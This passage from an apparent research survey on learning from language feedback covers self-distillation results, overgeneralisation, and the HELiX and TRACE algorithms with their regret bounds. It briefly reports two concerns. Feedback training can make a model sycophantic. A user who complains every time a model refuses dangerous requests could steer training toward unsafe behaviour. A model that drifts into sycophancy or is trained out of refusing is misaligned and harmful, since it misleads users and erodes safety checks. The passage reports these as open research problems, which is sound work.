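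Researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 real conversations chosen because they contained signs of feedback. Its score on an instruction-following test rose from 83.9% to 85.0%, and its win rate on AlpacaEval, a comparison of chatbot answers, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. With randomly chosen conversations, the gains were about half as large. The gains probably did not come from copying the replies in these conversations, which other models had written. When the researchers trained the smaller Qwen3-4B to copy those replies, its AlpacaEval win rate fell from 37.9% to 18.9%.

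The gains were larger when the model adapted to a single user. After 50 exchanges with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, the trained model's responses beat the original's more than 85% of the time. When the user's preference reversed after 250 exchanges, the model adapted to the new one. But the model that simulated this user also judged the results, and real people's preferences are less consistent than one written into a prompt. These tests measure individual replies, so they don't show whether follow-up messages can teach an agent to carry out a long task.

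### Applying a comment too widely

A lasting change can also apply too broadly. A user's valid request for a more formal email could make the model formal with everyone. *RLVF* (2024) studies this problem, called overgeneralisation. Each of its sample comments includes a limit on where it applies, for example "Use vernacular English in country music lyrics". A model that learned only the first half of that comment would also use vernacular English elsewhere, such as in chemistry lessons.

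Later results are somewhat reassuring, though indirect. In Kleine Buening and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-8B learned three compatible preferences one after another and kept the earlier ones, and its general knowledge did not decline. When Hübotter and colleagues trained on programming, the average score on four tests of unrelated abilities fell from 43.5 to 42.4 with SDPO and to 41.8 with GRPO. Creative writing fell most, from 13.7 to 11.1 with SDPO.

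These checks would catch general damage but could easily miss a model applying a comment outside its proper context. For example, a formal answer to a casual question can still be correct and score well. The near-zero response to unrelated messages doesn't rule this out either, because overgeneralisation begins with a relevant comment. A direct test would train a model on comments like those in RLVF and then measure how often it applies each one where it shouldn't.

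### Bad critiques and models that cannot use them

The loss in SDPO contains no reward, so if the feedback in the Frogger example had wrongly convinced the teacher that "left" was best, training would still have moved the student towards "left" and the loss would still have fallen. Song and colleagues' version has some protection against bad critiques. If a quarter of first attempts succeed and a bad critique leads to a failed second attempt, that attempt earns 0 − 0.25 = −0.25, so training makes it less likely. This protection requires a reliable reward, which is often missing where written feedback would be most useful.

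Zeng and colleagues measured how much the quality of critiques depends on what the reviewer knows. Their reviewer normally had the reference solution, the scoring criteria and the customer's hidden instructions. When it lacked this information, the agents' success on τ²-Bench fell by 7.5 points on average, and the two smallest Gemma agents did worse than agents trained without critiques on the informed reviewer's corrected actions. Replacing the reviewer's detailed guidelines with a brief prompt did little harm to two of the three agents tested, as long as the reviewer still had the task information.

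A model must be able to interpret feedback to benefit from it, even when the feedback is accurate. SDPO's advantage over GRPO grew with model size, and SDPO did worse than GRPO with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Mixing in some of GRPO's reward signal helped a similarly weak model but slightly hurt stronger ones. When Li and colleagues applied SDPO to a model that had not yet learned to follow instructions, performance collapsed almost to zero. VPD delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. Both methods also did worse than GRPO when used to train models on hard mathematics problems, perhaps because slightly wrong guidance about one step of a derivation can ruin the rest.

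Newer work tries to control the teacher's influence on agents that act over many steps. *What and When to Distill* (2026) combines distillation with reward-based training. *ECOS* (2026) calibrates the teacher using feedback from the environment, which made training about 30% slower than with GRPO in one test.

Models can also fail by holding on to their first answer. Klissarov and colleagues describe how Gemini 2.5 Flash, before their training, received a precise mathematical correction, defended its original answer, and then repeated it without further reasoning. Their training made this less common, but they say it might also make models sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with the user. The teacher in their conversations had the correct solution, so the student had little reason to learn when to disagree. One way to test this would be to include teachers who are sometimes wrong and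 reward the student for keeping a correct answer.

Users may also give wrong feedback deliberately. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a sincere correction from an attempt to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour. For example, a user who complains every time the model refuses a dangerous request gives clear, relevant feedback, and SDPO would learn from it.

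## Mathematical results on learning from language feedback

A proof can show that a learner must succeed whenever certain conditions hold, and how quickly, whereas an experiment shows what one system did with one collection of sentences. A proof can also show how much faster learning from words can be than learning from scores, and a simple guessing game shows why.

### A hidden string of ten bits

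A program picks a string of ten zeros and ones, and the agent has to find it. If the program only answers "right" or "wrong", each wrong guess rules out just one of the 1,024 possible strings, so the agent may need 1,024 guesses. If the program instead names the wrong bits, the agent never needs more than two. For example, it guesses 0000000000, reads "bits 2, 3 and 7 are wrong", and answers 0110001000. With twenty bits, the agent may need over a million guesses if it is only told "right" or "wrong", but still at most two if it is told which bits are wrong.

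*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) uses this game, with strings of any length, as a case where feedback makes learning exponentially faster. The size of the speedup depends on the score, though. If the program reported how many bits were correct, the agent could flip one bit at a time, see whether the number rose, and finish within 11 guesses. The agent learns quickly from feedback because it knows which bits are wrong. A sentence conveys this easily, but so could ten separate scores, one for each bit.

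### The formal problem

In Xu and colleagues' model, the agent picks an action A_t in each round t and receives a sentence O_t, which comes from an unknown distribution f*(A_t). The action also earns a reward r*(A_t) between 0 and 1, but the agent never sees it. Regret measures how much reward the agent has missed after T rounds:

Regret(T) = Σ_t ( max_a r*(a) − E[ r*(A_t) ] )

The aim is for the average regret per round to approach zero.

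The agent starts with a set of hypotheses. Each hypothesis η is a text that describes the task fully enough to determine the reward r_η(a) of every action and the feedback f_η(a) that the action would receive. For a film recommender, it could describe one user's tastes. The true hypothesis is η*. Xu and colleagues make three assumptions:

1. **Known reward mapping.** The set contains η*, and the agent can work out r_η for every η in it. It knows which films a fantasy fan would enjoy, but not whether this user is a fantasy fan.
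2. **Verifier.** The agent has a function ℓ(a, o, η) between 0 and 1. It equals 0 if feedback o on action a is consistent with η, and is positive otherwise.
3. **Unbiased feedback.** For every a and η, the hypothesis η minimises E[ ℓ(a, O, η′) ] over all η′ when O comes from f_η(a). In other words, no false hypothesis fits the feedback better, on average, than the true one.

The verifier checks only whether the feedback contradicts a hypothesis. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0, 0.1 or 0.5. The agent bets on heads and reads "match". This rules out 0 but not 0.1 or 0.5. If the feedback added that the coin seems to favour tails, a good verifier could count that against 0.5 as well.

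These assumptions don't ensure that the agent learns anything. A verifier that accepts every hypothesis satisfies the third assumption, because all hypotheses then fit equally well. The analysis also needs a measure of how much information the feedback gives about the reward.

### The transfer eluder dimension

The transfer eluder dimension is the length of the longest list of actions in which feedback on the earlier actions never determines the reward of the next one. If it is small, a few pieces of feedback are enough to determine the rewards of all the actions, including those the agent has never tried. The name comes from the ordinary eluder dimension, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2013 for learners that observe rewards.

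Formally, an action a depends on earlier actions a₁, …, a_n, at precision ε, if every pair of hypotheses η and η′ that satisfies

Σ_i ( E[ ℓ(a_i, O, η) ] − min_η″ E[ ℓ(a_i, O, η″) ] ) ≤ ε², with O from f_η′(a_i)

also satisfies

|r_η(a) − r_η′(a)| ≤ ε

The first line means that η fits the feedback η′ would produce almost as well as any hypothesis could. The second means that η and η′ then assign nearly the same reward to a. The dimension is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which no action depends on the earlier ones, using the same precision, ε or coarser, for the whole sequence.

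For the ten-bit string, if the feedback is only "right" or "wrong", the dimension is 1,023, because the reward of an untried string remains uncertain until only one possible string is left. If the feedback identifies the wrong bits, the dimension is 1, because the reply to any guess leaves only one possible string.

Xu and colleagues also work out the dimension for a reasoning problem with L steps and |S| options per step, where only a fully correct solution earns a reward:

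| Feedback on an attempt | Dimension grows in proportion to | With 4 steps and 10 options |
|---|---|---|
| Whether all steps are correct | \|S\|^L | 10,000 |
| Position of the first mistake | \|S\| × L | 40 |
| First mistake and its correction | L | 4 |
| The full solution | 1 | 1 |

The ranking agrees with GPL's results, where corrections that named a subgoal helped far more than yes/no answers.

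### HELiX

Xu and colleagues' algorithm, HELiX, repeats three steps:

1. **Eliminate.** Keep the hypotheses whose average verifier loss on all the feedback so far is within a small margin of the lowest.
2. **Check for agreement.** If one action is best under every remaining hypothesis, take it.
3. **Explore.** Otherwise, find the remaining hypothesis that promises the highest reward and take the action it recommends.

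In the bit game, HELiX starts with 1,024 hypotheses that each recommend a different string, so it picks one of them. If the reply names the wrong bits, one hypothesis survives and the second guess is correct. If the reply is only "wrong", 1,023 survive and HELiX has to explore again. Exploring optimistically makes sense because the agent earns the high reward if the hypothesis it picks is true, and informative feedback will tend to contradict the hypothesis if it is false.

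Under the three assumptions, the regret of HELiX is at most

Õ( T^(3/4) × (log N)^(1/4) × √d )

where d is the transfer eluder dimension, N is roughly the number of hypotheses that the verifier can tell apart, and Õ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. The bound on average regret shrinks as T^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. If the verifier works by squared error, T^(3/4) improves to √T, and halving takes four times as many.

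Xu and colleagues also prove that language feedback is no harder to learn from than reward, in the sense that d is no larger than the ordinary eluder dimension. This requires the feedback to reveal any difference in reward between two hypotheses:

|r_η(a) − r_η′(a)|² ≤ C × E[ ℓ(a, O, η′) − min_η″ E[ ℓ(a, O, η″) ] ], with O from f_η(a)

for some constant C. Much useful advice fails this test. "Pick the third one" gives away the best action but says nothing about what the other actions are worth. The dimension can then be infinite, although HELiX solves the problem in one step because every remaining hypothesis agrees on the action. A large dimension therefore doesn't show that a problem is hard. The ordinary version can also be too pessimistic. According to *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), it is exponentially large even for a single unit of a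 common kind of neural network, for which a different algorithm does better.

### HELiX with a language model

No computer can list every possible text, so the practical version of HELiX has a language model propose a few hypotheses that fit the history, with an action for each. The model then scores every action under every hypothesis. Xu and colleagues tested this on Battleship and Minesweeper, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet with three hypotheses per turn. HELiX earned more reward than the same model prompted to form one hypothesis and act on it, and the margin was larger in Minesweeper.

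It also used about four times as many tokens. Extra computation doesn't explain the whole gain, because a version without the agreement step used even more tokens and did worse. The contribution of the exploration step is less clear. Each action tends to score close to 1 under the hypothesis it came from, so ties must be common. HELiX breaks ties by taking whichever action the model wrote first, so the exploration step may often just select the model's first suggestion.

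### TRACE

A HELiX hypothesis describes the whole task. Li, Jiang and Li (2026), in *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback*, break the user's intent into separate requirements, so that misreading one remark does less damage. The user has K hidden requirements, which belong to a list of H candidates. In one of their examples, the user wants TV shows about sport from the 1980s, which makes three requirements out of 36 candidates. The algorithm, TRACE, works as follows:

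1. Start with no accepted requirements.
2. Propose one, such as "films only".
3. Make up to m recommendations that satisfy the proposal and everything accepted so far, and read the reply to each.
4. Drop the proposal as soon as a reply contradicts the requirements being tested. If none of the m replies does, accept it.
5. Repeat until the budget or the list of candidates runs out, then return a recommendation that meets all the accepted requirements.

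Li and colleagues separate two ways of using a reply. Falsification only detects whether the reply contradicts the requirements being tested. Identification also extracts the name of a requirement that the user wants. Suppose TRACE is testing the requirement "from the 1980s". The reply "I wanted something from the 90s" contradicts this requirement and names another. The reply "I wanted a comedy" names a missing requirement but doesn't contradict the one being tested, so the test continues. TRACE tests extracted requirements first but accepts only those that pass.

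If each test of a wrong proposal has probability q of producing a contradiction, the proposal passes all m tests with probability (1 − q)^m. At q = 0.3, that probability is 17% after 5 tests and 0.5% after 15.

With falsification alone, TRACE picks candidates without guidance, so the number of proposals it must test grows roughly in proportion to H. With identification, the number grows in proportion to K/p_ext, where p_ext is the lowest probability that a reply contradicting a wrong proposal also yields a true requirement the agent was missing. If K = 3 and p_ext = 0.5, K/p_ext is 6, whether there are 36 candidates or 36,000.

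The full formulas contain large constants. To find all the requirements with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the theorems allow for this many proposals:

Falsification: H × ln(2K/δ)

Identification: (64/p_ext) × ( K + ln(4/δ) )

For 36 candidates, three requirements and δ = 0.05, falsification needs at most 173 proposals and identification at most 473, even if p_ext is 1. Identification has the smaller guaranteed maximum only from about 99 candidates. The theorems describe how the number of proposals grows, and real runs can need far fewer than the maximum. For example, TRACE found the sport shows after four proposals.

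### Film recommendations

Li and colleagues tested mainly on RecMovie, a task from LLF-Bench in which the agent recommends three titles at a time and a program replies with stock sentences. They ran it with 100 simulated users and limited the number of lists each method could submit. TRACE used identification and five tests per proposal.

| Method | Success with 20 lists | Success with 60 lists |
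|---|---|---|
| TRACE | 73% | 86% |
| Best prompted language model | 42% | 48% |

The prompted methods received the same extracted requirements as TRACE, but they used Qwen3-4B, a small model, to generate titles. TRACE made no language-model calls. It interpreted the replies with handwritten rules and used a generator that only produces recommendations meeting the requirements under test. The gap therefore partly reflects how well each method could find suitable titles.

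A better experiment for checking the central idea removed the tests but kept the rules for interpreting replies, so the agent accepted every extracted requirement immediately. Success fell from 90% (with 15 tests per proposal and neither the 20-list nor the 60-list cap) to 23%. Without tests, the agent collected all the true requirements in 94% of runs, but it also collected false ones that ruled out good titles. When Li and colleagues replaced half of the extracted requirements with wrong ones, TRACE still succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 8% without tests.

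The tests require a patient user. Under the 20-list limit, TRACE needed an average of 18.6 rounds of feedback with five tests per proposal. With one test, the average fell to 4.4 rounds, but success fell to 65%. In the run about sport shows, 42 of the 46 replies repeated the previous one. Unlike a program, a person would probably stop answering or say something the rules couldn't interpret.

Li and colleagues tested the effect of H in Mastermind, a code-guessing game, using three positions and an increasing number of colours. As the number of candidates rose from 9 to 60, the number of proposals falsification tested rose from 9 to 51, and its success rate fell from 100% to 74%. Identification still succeeded at least 99% of the time, but its proposals rose from 4 to 18, even though K/p_ext doesn't contain H. The likely reason is that p_ext fell, since a guess is less likely to hit the right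 colour, and so reveal it, when there are more colours.

### When the assumptions fail

All these guarantees require the truth to be among the hypotheses or candidates. If a user cares about something not on the list, elimination still selects an answer, but only the least bad of the wrong ones. Xu and colleagues checked ten Battleship runs by hand and found that the model's hypotheses included the true one in about 96% of steps. These hypotheses were short thoughts about where a ship might be, much looser than the complete descriptions the theory requires. The model also proposed some impossible hypotheses. In one published transcript, it looked for a two-cell ship, although the ships in the game had five, four and three cells.

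The agent also needs a reliable interpreter. If the true hypothesis's expected verifier loss is up to Δ above the minimum, HELiX's regret bound gains a term of order √Δ per round, which doesn't shrink as the agent learns. An error of 0.01 can therefore add something like 0.1 per round to the bound. Real interpreters can be much less reliable. In RLHTF, the language model mislabelled nearly three in ten squares.

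TRACE tolerates wrong extractions because it tests them, but its proofs assume that the contradiction detector never raises a false alarm. If the detector wrongly reported a contradiction 5% of the time, a true requirement would pass 15 tests with probability 0.95^15, or about 46%. Adding tests therefore rejects more right proposals as well as more wrong ones. When Li and colleagues replaced their handwritten detector with Qwen3-4B, the share of falsification runs that produced a satisfactory list at any point fell from 57% to 21%. A larger model might do better, but they didn't test one as the detector.

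Repeated tests help only if the errors are independent. If a user says "the 90s" but means films set in the 1990s, all 15 replies will contain the same misunderstanding. The assumption of unbiased feedback excludes such users. Li and colleagues' guarantee for identification also requires every wrong candidate to conflict with the true requirements. The wrong decade does conflict with them, but "under an hour long" does not, because many 1980s sport shows are that short. TRACE could accept such a requirement and still recommend something suitable, but the K/p_ext bound would no longer apply.

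Finally, the feedback has to be informative, which putting it in words doesn't guarantee. Misra, Pacchiano and Schapire (2024), in *Provable Interactive Learning with Hindsight Instruction Feedback*, analyse a teacher who looks at what the agent did and names the instruction it would have fitted, much as in ADEL. They construct a case with two instructions, A and B, and K possible responses. The teacher names A or B with equal probability for every response except one, for which the teacher names A slightly more often (60% of the time with 100 responses and 10,000 rounds). The agent can find this response only by trying them all repeatedly, so for any algorithm there is a case where regret over T rounds grows at least in proportion to √(KT).

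Misra and colleagues avoid this dependence on K by assuming more structure. They suppose that the probability of an instruction x for a response y in situation s is a dot product of two short vectors:

P(x | y, s) = f(x) · g(y, s)

The agent knows g, which describes its own behaviour, and must learn f, which describes the language. Each remark provides information about every response with a similar vector. Regret grows as √T and depends on the length of the vectors, not on the number of responses. A pretrained network could supply g, but the proof assumes g is exactly right.

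### Single choices and many steps

Most of these theorems concern single choices. Xu and colleagues' model has no state, and the same action always earns the same reward. A whole trajectory can count as one action, as it does for Misra and colleagues, but an eight-move Frogger crossing then becomes one of 5⁸ = 390,625 actions. HELiX would have to find the best of these under each hypothesis, a planning problem that the theory assumes is already solved. Xu and colleagues' extension to changing situations doesn't help, because the agent's actions still don't influence what comes next. Strictly speaking, the theorem doesn't cover Battleship either, because a second shot at the same square gains nothing.

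TRACE has the same limit. Li and colleagues applied it to travel planning, but they treated each complete plan as one action. With Qwen3-4B writing the plans, TRACE accepted all the true requirements in 84% of cases, but only 16% of the final plans passed every check. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the figures were 86% and 90%. The theorems cover only how an agent learns what the user wants, and an agent that has learned this may still be unable to produce it.

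Researchers have also begun to use such theory to justify training methods. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) applies the transfer eluder dimension to argue that critiques are no harder to learn from than rewards, while learning from reward alone becomes exponentially harder as the sequence gets longer. But the HELiX guarantee is for an algorithm that eliminates hypotheses, which a language model trained by gradient steps doesn't do. Song and colleagues analyse the gradient steps themselves, and this analysis led them to compare each second attempt with the average of the first attempts.

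Some results do cover many steps, but with scores as feedback instead of sentences. *Learning Markov Decision Processes under Fully Bandit Feedback* (2026) reports bounds for an agent that acts for n steps and receives a yes-or-no verdict on each of m segments. Regret grows with exp(n/m), and a matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can avoid this exponential growth. Similarly, an agent in the bit game may need 1,024 guesses if it gets one verdict on the whole string. With a separate verdict on each half it needs at most 32, because each guess tests both halves at once, and with a verdict on each pair of bits it needs at most four. If the agent instead receives the sum of the rewards in each segment, regret no longer grows exponentially.

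A sentence that correctly identifies which part of an attempt failed contains at least as much information as a verdict on that part, so the benefit of smaller segments should carry over to language. The bound for DAgger also covers many steps, but it applies to language feedback only after something has translated the feedback into actions, and it doesn't account for translation errors.
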